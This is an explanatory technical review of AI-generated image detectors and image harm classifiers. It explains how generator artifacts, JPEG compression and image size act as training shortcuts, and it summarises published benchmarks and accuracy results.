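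A detector trained on the spectra of horse photographs and their copies averaged 94.0% accuracy across 14 categories of CycleGAN test images. Its training data contained the artifact but no generated content, yet it did about as well as a detector trained on CycleGAN's horse images (92.9%). *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) describes a similar method for latent diffusion, pairing photographs with copies that the model has compressed and rebuilt.

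Generated images also differ from photographs in ways that don't involve a repeating pattern. In natural images, power falls to about a quarter each time the frequency doubles. The 2023 study by Corvi and colleagues found that photographs followed this rule closely, while images from nearly all the generators departed from it, often because they had too little detail at middle frequencies. The generators also reproduced diagonal detail poorly.

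Some traces come from a generator's training data. Two diffusion models trained on compressed bedroom photos reproduced the grid that compression had left in the photos. Blurring, resizing or strong compression can weaken or completely hide other traces after an image is generated, so an image that has passed through a social network may carry much less of its generator's fingerprint than the original file.

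### Early detectors recognised unfamiliar GANs

If all generators enlarge images in similar ways, a detector trained on one might recognise the others. Early results were discouraging, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) obtained much better ones in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They trained a standard 50-layer image network on 360,000 photographs and 360,000 images from a single GAN, ProGAN, covering 20 categories of objects. They tested it on images from ten other networks, including other GANs, a face-swapping tool and a network that sharpens low-resolution pictures.

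They measured average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. Random guessing scores about 50% when half the test images are generated. One version of the detector scored above 84% on nine of the ten unfamiliar networks, including 99.6% on StyleGAN, which is built much like ProGAN. It scored 70.5% on the sharpening network. Without further training, the detector scored 99.1% on a new version of StyleGAN that came out after the paper's first draft.

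Randomly blurring and compressing half of the training images raised the detector's average precision on GauGAN, which turns rough layouts into pictures, from 67.0% to 98.1%, probably because it kept the detector from relying on the most fragile traces. But the same treatment lowered average precision on the sharpening network from 93.6% to 63.9%, because that network's output differs from a photograph only in the finest details, which blurring removes. Average precision over all the test generators rose from 81.3% to 91.4% when the training images covered sixteen categories instead of two.

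Nearly all of these networks built images by repeated upsampling and filtering. Wang and colleagues expected their detector to work on future generators only if those used similar building blocks. Diffusion models soon made it possible to test this expectation.

### When "real" means everything else

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023), in *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, tested the same kind of detector on newer generators. It correctly identified more than 98% of the real images in every test set, but detected only 3.1% of the images from a latent diffusion model, 4.7% from another diffusion model and 4.9% from an open-source version of DALL-E. Its overall accuracy was near chance, between 51% and 53%, because it labelled almost every image as real.

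To find out why, the researchers plotted the detector's internal features for four groups of images: ProGAN images, the photographs used to train ProGAN, latent diffusion images and the photographs used to train the latent diffusion model. The ProGAN images formed a tight cluster, and the other three groups merged into one. The detector had learned to recognise ProGAN's artifact but had learned little about photographs. Ojha and colleagues call "real" a sink class because any image without the known artifact ends up in it. They think this happens because spotting the artifact is enough to reduce the training error, so training does little to make the network learn all the ways an image can look real. This is what we would expect from the experiments with digits and vehicles in the previous section.

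The failure also occurs in the other direction. In 2022, Corvi and colleagues trained one detector on ProGAN images and another of the same design on Latent Diffusion images, then tested both on images from 12 generators. They cropped, resized and compressed the test images to imitate what happens to images on social media. The table gives the results for six of the generators.

| Test generator | Trained on ProGAN: accuracy | Trained on ProGAN: AUROC | Trained on Latent Diffusion: accuracy | Trained on Latent Diffusion: AUROC |
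|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN | 99.9% | 1.00 | 52.0% | 0.78 |
| StyleGAN2 | 63.3% | 0.95 | 58.0% | 0.85 |
| Latent Diffusion | 52.4% | 0.89 | 97.1% | 1.00 |
| Stable Diffusion | 58.1% | 0.94 | 99.7% | 1.00 |
| DALL-E 2 | 50.0% | 0.64 | 50.4% | 0.74 |
| ADM | 50.6% | 0.77 | 52.9% | 0.82 |

A detector trained on Latent Diffusion images could also detect images from Stable Diffusion, which leaves very similar artifacts, but not those from DALL-E 2 or ADM. So "diffusion model" is too broad a category to predict which images a detector will recognise.

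The AUROC results complicate the idea of a sink class. The detector trained on ProGAN had an accuracy of only 52.4% on Latent Diffusion, but its AUROC was 0.89. It usually gave generated images higher scores than photographs, which is some evidence of a shared artifact, but the scores were too low to cross the threshold. Averaging the two detectors' outputs gave an accuracy of 64.5% over all 12 generators. Readjusting the scores with two photographs and two generated images per generator raised it to 87.8%, although accuracy on DALL-E 2 was still only 66.9%.

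Ojha and colleagues detected generated images using features from the pretrained encoder CLIP, which they left unchanged, instead of training a full network for the task. In one method, they stored the features of ProGAN images and photographs and gave each new image the label of its nearest neighbours. In the other, they trained a single linear layer on the features. Both methods averaged about 82% to 84% on the diffusion models and DALL-E, compared with 53% to 58% for the fully trained networks. When they trained the linear layer on latent diffusion images instead, its average precision on GANs was 97.3%, against 60.2% for a fully trained network.

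The benefit depended on keeping CLIP frozen. When the researchers trained the whole CLIP network on the ProGAN images, its average accuracy over all test generators was 60.6%, slightly worse than the 64.7% of the older network design. The pretraining data also mattered, since two encoders pretrained on ImageNet did much worse than CLIP even when frozen. A developer who builds a harm classifier on a pretrained encoder can likewise train only a small layer or adjust the whole network, and these results suggest that adjusting the whole network leaves more room for learning one generator's traces.

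### Detectors in 2026

Detectors now seem close to solving the test that Ojha and colleagues introduced. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 97.3% for a detector trained only on ProGAN images and their matching photographs, compared with 81.4% for the earlier linear layer on CLIP features. But most of the generators are several years old, and researchers have had time to design their methods around this test.

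Results on current generators are much worse. *AIGI-26* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 published detectors, as their developers had released them, on 126,600 images from 26 generators released or updated in 2025 and 2026, and on the same number of real images matched by topic. Most detectors had an accuracy close to 50%, and many again labelled nearly everything as real. AIDE, a detector from 2025, correctly classified 99.3% of the real images but only 0.1% of the generated ones. The original detector by Wang and colleagues detected 9.4% of the generated images. The CLIP-based detector by Ojha and colleagues made errors of both kinds, correctly classifying 54.8% of the real images and 50.9% of the generated ones.

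The newest generators still leave traces that some detectors can learn. Ding and colleagues retrained the detectors on 12,660 images, including about 240 from each generator. AIDE's accuracy rose to 87.1%, and the design by Wang and colleagues, by then almost seven years old, reached 84.8%. A new detector designed for this dataset reached 88.5%. Three of the retrained detectors stayed below 60%, so not every design can pick up the new traces. The test images came from the same 26 generators as the training images, so these results don't show that different generators leave the same artifacts.

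*SciFigDetect* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether two recent generators, Nano Banana Pro and GPT-image-1.5, share traces. The researchers used language models to describe figures in published scientific papers, then had the generators draw new versions. Both generators drew many of the same figures, so differences in subject matter can't explain much of the result. The researchers also gave all the images the same file format and matched their sizes.

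After training on Nano Banana figures, the detector Effort caught 97.57% of figures from that generator but only 28.40% of the GPT figures. It recognised 99.72% of the real figures, but again labelled most generated figures from an unfamiliar generator as real. The table shows the average over nine detectors.

| Training generator | Nano Banana figures detected | GPT figures detected |
|---|---|---|
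| Nano Banana | 83.3% | 48.7% |
| GPT | 26.1% | 87.5% |

One detector, NPR, is an apparent exception to this pattern. After training on Nano Banana figures, it caught 87.7% of the GPT figures. But it also flagged about a third of the real ones, so part of its success came from labelling more images as generated.

Training on both generators raised Effort's average accuracy over the three groups (real, Nano Banana and GPT) to 95.58%, but PatchFor, which examines small patches of an image, still caught only 11.6% of the Nano Banana figures. Scientific figures are full of text and straight lines, so the exact numbers may not hold for photographs. The detectors may also have partly learned each generator's drawing style, which is also a generator artifact but is much easier to see than a faint stripe.

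Detectors do even worse on images that people encounter online. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed news reports, fact-checks and social media posts to collect 600 images generated or edited with AI and 638 photographs of similar subjects. On average, ten detectors caught 27.6% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 11.6% of the photographs, giving a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on AI images and photographs) of 58.0%. Every detector did worse than its average on eight earlier benchmarks, and the best performer on those benchmarks dropped from 95.0% to 60.6%.

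AUROC also fell for all ten detectors, by 0.07 to 0.45, so a better threshold wouldn't have closed the gap. Unfamiliar generators are only one possible reason for the drop. Many of the images had been compressed or screenshotted, and some were photographs with one small edited area, so most of their pixels came from a camera.

Eight general-purpose AI models that accept images did better, averaging 73.1% without specific training for this task. Part of their advantage came from recognising what the picture showed. For example, one model's response to a generated image of the Hollywood sign on fire noted that the sign had survived the real fire. The models also used captions and watermarks. On 126 images taken from posts or collages, cropping away the surrounding material reduced the share that Gemini 3.8 Flash detected from 77.8% to 60.3%.

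### Removing what is specific to one generator

If detectors fail because they learn traces peculiar to one generator, removing those traces before training should help. Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine generators in *Out-of-Distribution AI-Generated Image Detection with Zero-Phase Deconvolution for Residual Whitening*. They began with each image's noise residual, in which neighbouring pixels tend to vary together in a way that differs between generators. For example, one generator might leave specks that spread sideways.

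The researchers measured these relationships in small patches of each residual and recorded them in a covariance matrix, Σ. Multiplying the patches by Σ^(−1/2) makes the pixels uncorrelated, which is called whitening. In practice, they approximated this with a 32 by 32 pixel filter, calculated separately for each image.

Each detector was trained on 600 photographs and 600 images from one generator, then tested on the other eight generators. Whitening the residuals, which removes their correlations, raised average accuracy on unfamiliar generators by 12.6 percentage points compared with training on ordinary images. Residuals without whitening raised it by only 3.7 points, so most of the improvement came from removing the correlations. The detector trained on DALL-E 2 images gained the most, at 31.8 points.

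A statistical comparison of the sources supports this explanation. Before whitening, the distances between generators varied widely. Afterwards, most generators were close together and apart from the photographs. Firefly and GLIDE became clear outliers, and detection improved less for them. The training sets were small and all nine generators date from 2023 or earlier, so it isn't known whether the method would help with the generators in AIGI-26.

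Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Pattern and Content Bias*, change the training rather than the images. One part of their system predicts which generator made each image, and the feature extractor learns to make those predictions fail while still separating generated images from photographs. They report an average gain of 10.89% in accuracy over earlier methods. In both studies, detectors did better on new generators after losing some of the information about which generator made an image. This is further evidence that detectors trained in the ordinary way rely on that information.

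### What carries over to harm classifiers

The detector results make the source shortcut plausible for harm classifiers. Network designs from 2019 can still learn to recognise generators from 2026, given a few hundred examples from each generator. If a developer trains a harm classifier on thousands of generated harmful images and on harmless images that are mostly photographs, the classifier could probably learn to detect the generators' artifacts, even if nobody can see them.

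Artifacts are often specific to one generator, so the shortcut could cause a classifier to miss harmful images from other generators. Suppose that all the synthetic images in the earlier example, which made up 95% of the harmful training images and 5% of the harmless ones, came from one generator. The harmful scene scored 0.99 when generated and 0.32 as a photograph. It would also score 0.32 if it came from a newer generator whose artifacts the classifier doesn't recognise, because the classifier would treat it like a photograph.

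The harmless generated picnic that scored 0.68 would score less than 0.01 if it came from the newer generator. So the shortcut would make the classifier miss harm in both photographs and images from new generators, but it would cause false alarms only on images from the old generator and others that leave similar traces. Developers often test with a held-out generator, one whose output they never use for training. Such a test could reveal the missed harm, but it might show no false alarms even if the classifier relies heavily on artifacts.

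Adding more generators to the training set may not remove the shortcut. In SciFigDetect, most detectors trained on both generators learned to recognise both. If all the generated images in a harm dataset are harmful, a second generator may give the classifier a second artifact to associate with harm. To avoid this, the dataset also needs harmless examples from the same generators, in similar proportions.

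The comparison with detectors is seriously limited because detectors and harm classifiers are trained for different tasks. Researchers trained the detectors to separate generated images from real ones, and often matched the content of the two groups so that little except the source could help. Detector accuracy therefore shows how well a network can identify the source when it has to. A harm classifier can learn from the harm itself, so detector accuracy doesn't show how much the classifier will use the source.

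Corvi and colleagues (2022) advise detector builders against shrinking images to fit a network's input, a common practice in image classification, because it can erase the faint traces generators leave. A harm classifier that shrinks every upload may lose some of these traces by accident, but this would only partly protect it from learning them. Resizing and compressing the test images reduced the average AUROC of the study's best detector, trained on ProGAN, only from 0.93 to 0.91.

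Features from pretrained encoders may reflect content more than artifacts. When Zhang, He and colleagues plotted CLIP features before any further training, the images grouped by what they showed, not by whether they were generated. After training to detect generated images, the features grouped by generator. A classifier trained on harm labels might therefore use content first, since content dominates the features it starts with. But a plot shows only the most prominent differences. Ojha and colleagues trained a linear layer that could identify an image's source from the same kind of unchanged CLIP features, so a harm classifier built on them could use artifacts as well as content.

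## Do detectors learn the generator or the way the dataset was assembled?

The photographs and generated images in a detector's training set are usually collected in different ways. Photographs from the web are mostly compressed and vary in shape and size, while generated images often come straight from the generator, uncompressed and all the same size. A detector can then score well by learning these differences, without recognising any generator artifact.

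### What compression leaves in the pixels

The JPEG format splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It divides the strength of each pattern by a number from a quantisation table and rounds the result. If a pattern has a strength of 37 and the table entry is 10, the file stores a 4, and the strength becomes 40 when the picture is reopened. With an entry of 3, the file stores a 12, which gives 36. Larger entries save more space but lose more detail. After rounding, every strength is a multiple of its table entry. A picture that has only ever been a PNG lacks this regularity because the PNG format loses nothing.

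GenImage, a widely used dataset for training and testing detectors, pairs JPEG photographs from ImageNet with PNG images from eight generators. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, trained a standard 50-layer network on it and compressed the generated test images. Even light compression made the detector label many more of them as real. Compression might have done this by erasing generator artifacts, so the researchers repeated the test with uncompressed portrait photographs, which have no such artifacts. A detector trained on images from Midjourney, a commercial generator, correctly labelled 80.5% of the portraits as real. This rose to 94.8% after light compression and 100% after stronger compression, which shows that the detector had partly learned to treat compression as a sign that an image is real.

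The detector had also learned to use image size. Each generator in GenImage produces square images of one fixed size, from 128 to 1,024 pixels a side, while most of the photographs are around 450. The network resizes every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, but the amount of resizing leaves a trace. Even after the researchers had matched the compression, a detector trained on BigGAN's 128-pixel images made most of its mistakes on very small photographs, and one trained on Midjourney's 1,024-pixel images did worse on large ones.

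The researchers then trained new detectors on photographs and generated images with the same compression setting, similar sizes and the same mix of subjects. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, yet average accuracy across the eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7%. With a transformer network, it rose from 74.1% to 85.8%. The comparison is imperfect because the new detectors were tested with the PNG images compressed to match their training data. When trained on Stable Diffusion and tested on Wukong, the new detector was about 7 points less accurate than the original. The two generators produce images of the same size, so the original detector's success on Wukong had probably come partly from size.

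Grommelt and colleagues list five other datasets with similar differences, including those used by Wang and colleagues and by Ojha and colleagues. Some of the accuracy in the previous section may therefore reflect how the files were processed. Wang and colleagues randomly compressed some of their training images, which reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, because the photographs are then compressed twice and the generated images only once.

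Mismatched formats can distort a test even when the detector has had no training on the dataset. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examines a method that scores each image by how closely part of an image generator can reproduce it. On images from GenImage, one version's AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 under heavy compression, as if compression made generated images easier to detect. Saving every image at the same high JPEG quality beforehand reduced the rise from 0.022 to 0.011, and nearly all of the remaining rise came from BigGAN. AUROC without heavy compression changed by no more than 0.010, so the mismatch explained little of these methods' overall performance.

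### Measuring the bias

A fall in accuracy after compression can mean that the detector has lost useful evidence or that it treats compression as evidence. To separate the two, Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, measure how far a change to an image moves the detector's score:

Δ(x) = C(T(x)) − C(x).

Here C(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that image x is generated, and T is the change made to the image, such as compression. If compression only hides the evidence, the scores of photographs rise towards 0.5, those of generated images fall towards it, and the two average shifts roughly cancel. If both groups move in the same direction, the detector is biased. The overall measure is the absolute value of the sum of the two average shifts, averaged over several compression levels, and it ranges from 0 to 2.

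They tested this on three detectors built on CLIP, each trained on 800 photographs and 800 matching images from FLUX, a recent generator. The detectors differed only in the compression of their training images.

| Training images | Average shift for photographs | Average shift for generated images | Overall measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both classes randomly compressed | +0.08 | −0.03 | 0.05 |
| Only photographs compressed | −0.49 | −0.57 | 1.06 |
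| Only generated images compressed | +0.62 | +0.25 | 0.88 |

Even with the generator unchanged, an average shift would lower the second detector's score for a generated image from 0.95 to about 0.38, so the image would pass as real. The third detector's score for a photograph would rise from 0.05 to 0.67, so the photograph would be flagged.

The usual robustness test compresses all test images equally and reports accuracy. It gives similar results for the second and third detectors, even though they err in opposite directions. It can also make a biased detector look better. Ricker and colleagues also tested six published detectors, and on one dataset AIDE's average accuracy and AUROC improved with compression while its scores moved towards "real" for both real and generated images.

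Each of the six detectors was biased on at least one of compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale. The cause is less certain here than in the three-detector experiment. For example, all six reacted to rotation, perhaps because they had rarely seen rotated images in training.

### Files that reveal the answer

Two classes of images can both be saved as JPEG and still have been compressed differently. Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Fusion Under Component Failure*, tested a combination of detectors on 1,000 portrait photographs and 1,000 faces from StyleGAN, all of them JPEG files of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. After a reviewer's question, they examined the first 250 files in each class and found that the photographs all had one quantisation table and the generated faces all had another. The table entries summed to 1,483 for the photographs and 375 for the generated faces,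 so the photographs had lost much more detail.

A JPEG file stores its quantisation table in the header, so a short program could sort these files without reading the pixels. Most detectors don't take the header as input, but the table also affects the pixels. Three of the five scores in the combination came from versions of AIDE, which detects faint traces of the kind that compression alters.

The best of these versions had an AUROC of 0.996 on the faces but only 0.456 on 80 screenshots, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Taking a screenshot rescales and recompresses both real and generated pictures, so the detector may have lost a compression cue. It may also have failed to recognise unfamiliar generators, since its training data came from ProGAN, a close relative of StyleGAN. Singh and colleagues point out that compressing all the faces identically and testing again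 would distinguish between the two explanations, but they had not done so.

### Matching each photograph with its own copy

The subjects of the images can also mislead a detector. In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) tested three published detectors on generated versions of photographs from two collections. With the same detector and generator, the scores could change from mostly "real" to mostly "generated" depending on which collection the original photographs came from.

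One remedy is to make the generated class out of the photographs themselves. Besides its decoder, a latent diffusion model has an encoder that does the reverse, compressing a picture into a small grid. Passing a photograph x through both gives a copy,

x′ = decoder(encoder(x)),

that looks almost identical but carries the decoder's artifacts. The photograph and its copy form an aligned pair. They have the same subject, size and shape, so a detector trained to separate them has little to learn from except the artifacts. Zhang, Karaman and Chang had to train a special network to make such copies for GANs, but latent diffusion models already contain one.

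Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, applied this to 179,257 photographs. They compared their detector with an older one by Corvi and colleagues, which used the same network and the same collections of photographs. The older detector was trained on fully generated images of 256 by 256 pixels, while many of the photographs were larger. When images were cropped and resized during training, the generated images were therefore only ever enlarged, but many photographs were shrunk. The older detector learned this difference and became much less likely to flag generated images that had been shrunk. Shrinking changed the aligned detector's scores much less.

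Alignment also helped with unfamiliar generators. The older detector caught 82.1% of images from Playground, a model with a similar decoder but a much larger diffusion network. The aligned detector caught 94.9%, or 99.5% when each photograph and its copy appeared in the same training step. After random compression, blurring, resizing and colour changes, these detection rates fell to 24.3%, 61.3% and 76.4% respectively.

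In another experiment, Rajan and colleagues replaced the photographs with abstract patterns drawn by short computer programs. A detector trained only on these patterns and their copies caught at least 98% of unaltered images from each of six groups of generators, but it correctly labelled only 85% of real images, compared with more than 99% for the version trained on photographs. A detector can evidently learn to recognise a decoder with very little information about what photographs show.

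Guillaro and colleagues developed a similar method, B-Free, and compared several ways of making the generated training images. They used the same 51,517 photographs for every version and tested each one on images from seven generators and on images from three social networks.

| How the researchers made the generated images | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From a written description of each photograph | 0.935 | 61.9% |
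| With the encoder and decoder | 0.946 | 80.7% |
| With the diffusion steps as well | 0.947 | 81.4% |
| As above, plus copies with an object replaced | 0.980 | 92.2% |
| As above, plus more replacements and distortions | 0.993 | 96.4% |

Moving from descriptions to direct copies raised balanced accuracy by almost 19 points but AUROC by only 0.011. The first detector already ranked most images correctly, so alignment mainly moved scores to the correct side of the threshold. Most of the improvement in AUROC came later, from varying the content and adding distortions, so alignment explains only part of B-Free's final result.

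### Copies that are too sharp

A copy can still differ systematically from its photograph. JPEG compression removes fine detail, and Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) found in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable* that decoders tend to add some back. One published detector flagged 93% of the copies, but far fewer after the researchers removed a small part of the highest frequencies. The detector had apparently relied on the extra detail.

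Dual Data Alignment, their method, replaces the highest frequencies in each copy with those of the original photograph. It then blends the two pictures:

training image = r × photograph + (1 − r) × copy,

where r is a random number that varies from image to image. The result still counts as generated, but it is even closer to the photograph than the plain copy.

Chen and colleagues trained detectors on copies from one version of Stable Diffusion, with and without these extra steps. On GenImage, with the generated images compressed to match the photographs, the extra steps raised balanced accuracy from 86.2% to 95.5%. Accuracy also rose on images from BigGAN, which isn't a diffusion model. On a set of newer generators, the share of generated images detected rose from 84.2% to 94.0%, and for FLUX from 64.0% to 87.0%. Removing a difference unrelated to the generator's artifacts therefore made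 the detector better at finding those artifacts.

### Shortcuts that survive alignment

Rajan and colleagues found a remaining shortcut in their detector. Some of their photographs had been saved as WebP, another compressed format, and the copies didn't retain all the traces of that compression. The detector learned to associate WebP with real photographs, so strong WebP compression made it miss generated images. The version trained on computer-drawn patterns was much less affected, probably because the researchers controlled every step in making the patterns.

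Aligned detectors can also depend heavily on the decoder used in training. The two aligned detectors caught only 9.6% and 25.9% of images from FLUX, whose compressed grid has a different structure. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) repeats the method and finds that these detectors work well on generators that share the training decoder but poorly on others. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) attributes this to the narrow range of traces in the copies and adds copies made by a different kind of network.

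Detectors may also learn other shortcuts that nobody has identified. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection*, suspect this because their detector's training loss fell to about 0.2 within roughly 100 steps. Adding slight random noise to the image features slowed the fall and improved accuracy on unfamiliar generators. But an easily learned generator artifact would also make the loss fall quickly, so the speed alone is weak evidence of a shortcut.

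*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) reports a stronger test. When a latent diffusion model repaints part of a photograph, the whole picture passes through the encoder and decoder, so even the untouched area picks up traces of the decoder. The researchers restored the original pixels everywhere outside the repainted area, left the generated content unchanged, and saved all versions of the image in the same way. They did this for 30,000 photographs, in which the repainted area was typically about 4% of the picture.

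| Detector | Accuracy before the exchange | Accuracy after the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Corvi and colleagues | 94.2% | 55.4% |
| Hive Moderation (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% |
| Dual Data Alignment | 97.6% | 58.4% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% |

The repainted area was 4% both before and after the exchange, so it gave a detector equally little evidence in each case. When the researchers showed the detector by Corvi and colleagues only this area, its accuracy was about 75% before and after the exchange. They also varied the ingredients separately and recorded how often this detector flagged the result.

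| Image | Share flagged as generated |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the encoder and decoder, nothing repainted | 91% |
| Decoded background with the original object put back | 88% |
| Ordinary repainted image | 89% |
| Repainted object with the original background put back | 11% |

The detector was responding almost entirely to the decoded background. Unlike JPEG compression, this trace comes from the generator, but it shows only that the picture has passed through a decoder, not that any of its content is invented. Aligned training teaches detectors to tell decoded pictures from undecoded ones, so the failure of Dual Data Alignment is unsurprising. B-Free probably held up better because its training set included edited images with their original backgrounds restored. Nebioglu and colleagues also trained networks directly on exchanged images, which reached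 at most 75.3% accuracy, so the generated content offers some evidence, but it is much harder to use.

### The same fault in a harm dataset

Suppose a developer generates 10,000 violent images, saves them as PNG files, and adds 10,000 harmless JPEG photographs from the web. A classifier could label this training set perfectly by checking for traces of JPEG compression, without learning anything about violence or the generator.

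In use, this classifier would miss violent photographs in JPEG format, as well as the developer's own violent images after a social network had compressed them. It might flag a harmless drawing just because it was saved as a PNG. Shrinking every picture to a standard size wouldn't reliably fix this, since the detectors in the GenImage experiments shrank their input images and still learned both compression and size.

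Testing on a held-out generator can reveal reliance on one generator's artifacts, but it could hide reliance on file format. A classifier that relies on file format will catch all the new harmful images if the developer also saves them as PNG files, which would look like excellent generalisation. Compressing the same test images would expose the fault.

A dataset without any synthetic examples can have the same problem. If the harmful photographs came from an archive that used one JPEG setting and the harmless ones from a website that used another, the classifier could learn to tell them apart by compression instead of harm. The detectors in the audit by Singh and colleagues had the same kind of shortcut available.

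Aligned pairs can't solve the problem for harm classifiers in quite the way they do for detectors. A detector's two classes can show the same scenes, because a picture's content doesn't determine whether it is generated. In a harm dataset, content determines the label, so the classes have to differ in content, though they can still match in format, compression and size. A developer can also pass harmless photographs through an encoder and decoder and keep them in the harmless class, so that a decoder's trace no longer implies harm. Doing the same for the harmful class would require real harmful photographs, which were missing in the first place.

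## Do image harm classifiers perform equally on photographs and generated images?

Image harm classifiers usually do not perform equally on photographs and generated images. Some do better on photographs and others on generated images, and a single classifier can do better on generated images for one kind of harm and worse for another. No published study appears to have changed only the generator while keeping an image's content and label the same. Existing comparisons therefore can't separate the effect of generator artifacts from other problems that can lower a score, such as narrow training content, wrong labels and different policies.

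### Ten thousand images from two sources

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) make the most direct comparison in *UnsafeBench*. They took natural images from LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images, and AI-generated images from Lexica, an online gallery where most pictures come from Stable Diffusion. They searched both with the same 158 keywords, which covered 11 categories from OpenAI's content policy for its image generator DALL-E. The categories include sexual content and violence, but also spam, conspiracy theories and pictures that could influence an election.

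Two of the researchers independently labelled each image as safe, unsafe or unusable, and a third labelled the ones they disagreed about. The researchers discarded blurry and otherwise unusable images, which left 5,060 natural and 5,086 generated ones. Agreement between the annotators was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 means they agreed no more often than by chance and 1 means they always agreed. Kappa was similar for natural (0.49) and generated images (0.46), so inconsistent labels probably don't explain much of the difference between the sources.

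The researchers tested eight classifiers. Five were small models built to detect harm. The other three, LLaVA, InstructBLIP and GPT-4V, were general-purpose models that accept images, and the researchers prompted them to label each picture. The table shows F1 scores for sexual content, which seven of the eight cover.

| Classifier | Images used to train it to recognise harm | F1, natural images | F1, generated images |
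|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW_Detector | Natural | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | Natural | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | Generated | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | None (compares images with 20 sensitive terms) | 0.833 | 0.727 |
| LLaVA | None (general-purpose model) | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | None (general-purpose model) | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | None (general-purpose model) | 0.866 | 0.827 |

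Qu and colleagues think a key reason for these differences is how closely the test images resemble each classifier's training images. The first three rows fit this explanation. NSFW_Detector and MultiHeaded are the best pair to compare because both are small classifiers on top of CLIP. NSFW_Detector, which was trained on natural images, scored 0.105 lower on generated images, while MultiHeaded, which was trained on generated images, scored 0.123 higher on them. But LLaVA gained even more than MultiHeaded without any such training.

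### The classifier trained only on generated images

MultiHeaded was trained on only 800 images, all generated by text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion. If it relied on generator artifacts, it should do better on generated test images than on natural ones across its categories. The next table compares it with LLaVA and with Q16, a classifier trained on 2,941 natural images. In each cell, the first figure is for natural images and the second is for generated ones. The last column gives the F1 of a rule that flags every image.

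| Category | Share of images that are unsafe | MultiHeaded | LLaVA | Q16 | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 69% → 61% | 0.692 → 0.815 | 0.674 → 0.866 | – | 0.817 → 0.757 |
| Violence | 39% → 45% | 0.247 → 0.533 | 0.413 → 0.632 | 0.693 → 0.612 | 0.565 → 0.619 |
| Shocking | 27% → 72% | 0.644 → 0.780 | 0.714 → 0.826 | 0.630 → 0.836 | 0.421 → 0.835 |
| Political | 41% → 76% | 0.209 → 0.744 | 0.116 → 0.340 | 0.271 → 0.597 | 0.586 → 0.861 |
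| Hate | 22% → 10% | 0.320 → 0.225 | 0.227 → 0.169 | 0.641 → 0.336 | 0.354 → 0.178 |

These scores are hard to compare because the same keywords found very different proportions of unsafe images in the two collections, as the second column shows, and F1 tends to rise with that proportion. Q16's score of 0.836 on generated shocking images is almost exactly what it would have got by flagging every image, so it is weak evidence that Q16 handles them better than natural ones, which its developers trained it on.

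The same pattern holds across the benchmark. In 44 of the 51 combinations of classifier and category with scores for both photographs and generated images, F1 was higher on the source with the larger share of unsafe images. Much of the apparent effect of image source may therefore come from the mix of safe and unsafe images in the test.

However, the change in the mix of safe and unsafe images can't explain MultiHeaded's gains on sexual, violent and political images. For sexual content, its F1 rose even though the share of unsafe images fell. If MultiHeaded had caught the same share of unsafe images and wrongly flagged the same share of safe ones in both collections, the change in mix could have raised its F1 to at most 0.26 for violence and 0.24 for political images. This assumes that it does no worse than guessing on natural images. The actual scores were 0.533 and 0.744, so it handled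 the generated images better.

A classifier that relied on generator artifacts would behave this way, but there are other explanations. Some of the generated images may have been easier to classify. LLaVA's gain on violent images is too large for the mix to explain, and an image generated from a request for violence may show it more plainly than a photograph with a violent caption. But GPT-4V did slightly worse on generated violence, so the images were not easier for every model.

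MultiHeaded may also have been trained on similar subjects and styles. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* that the study introducing this classifier collected 404 unsafe prompts from Lexica, the gallery that later supplied the generated half of UnsafeBench. A classifier trained on images generated from such prompts could do well on Lexica images because it has learned which subjects and styles are common there.

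The best evidence that MultiHeaded's training mattered comes from the political category, where its F1 rose by 0.535, compared with 0.326 for Q16 and 0.224 for LLaVA. But in this category the policy forbids pictures of politicians, ballot boxes and protests, so a classifier can do well by recognising a few subjects.

MultiHeaded was less robust to small changes in generated images than in natural ones. Qu and colleagues slightly altered images that each classifier had labelled correctly, in most cases with changes designed to cause a mistake. MultiHeaded still labelled 50.7% of the natural images correctly, but only 40.8% of the generated ones. Most of the other classifiers tested this way, including those trained on natural images, also did worse on altered generated images. They were already less confident about generated images, so a small change could more easily change the label.

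### Oil paintings and grids

To find out why classifiers trained on photographs perform poorly on generated images, Qu and colleagues grouped the images that these classifiers got wrong. Many of the generated ones showed nudity or violence in an artistic style, and many were grids of four or nine smaller pictures.

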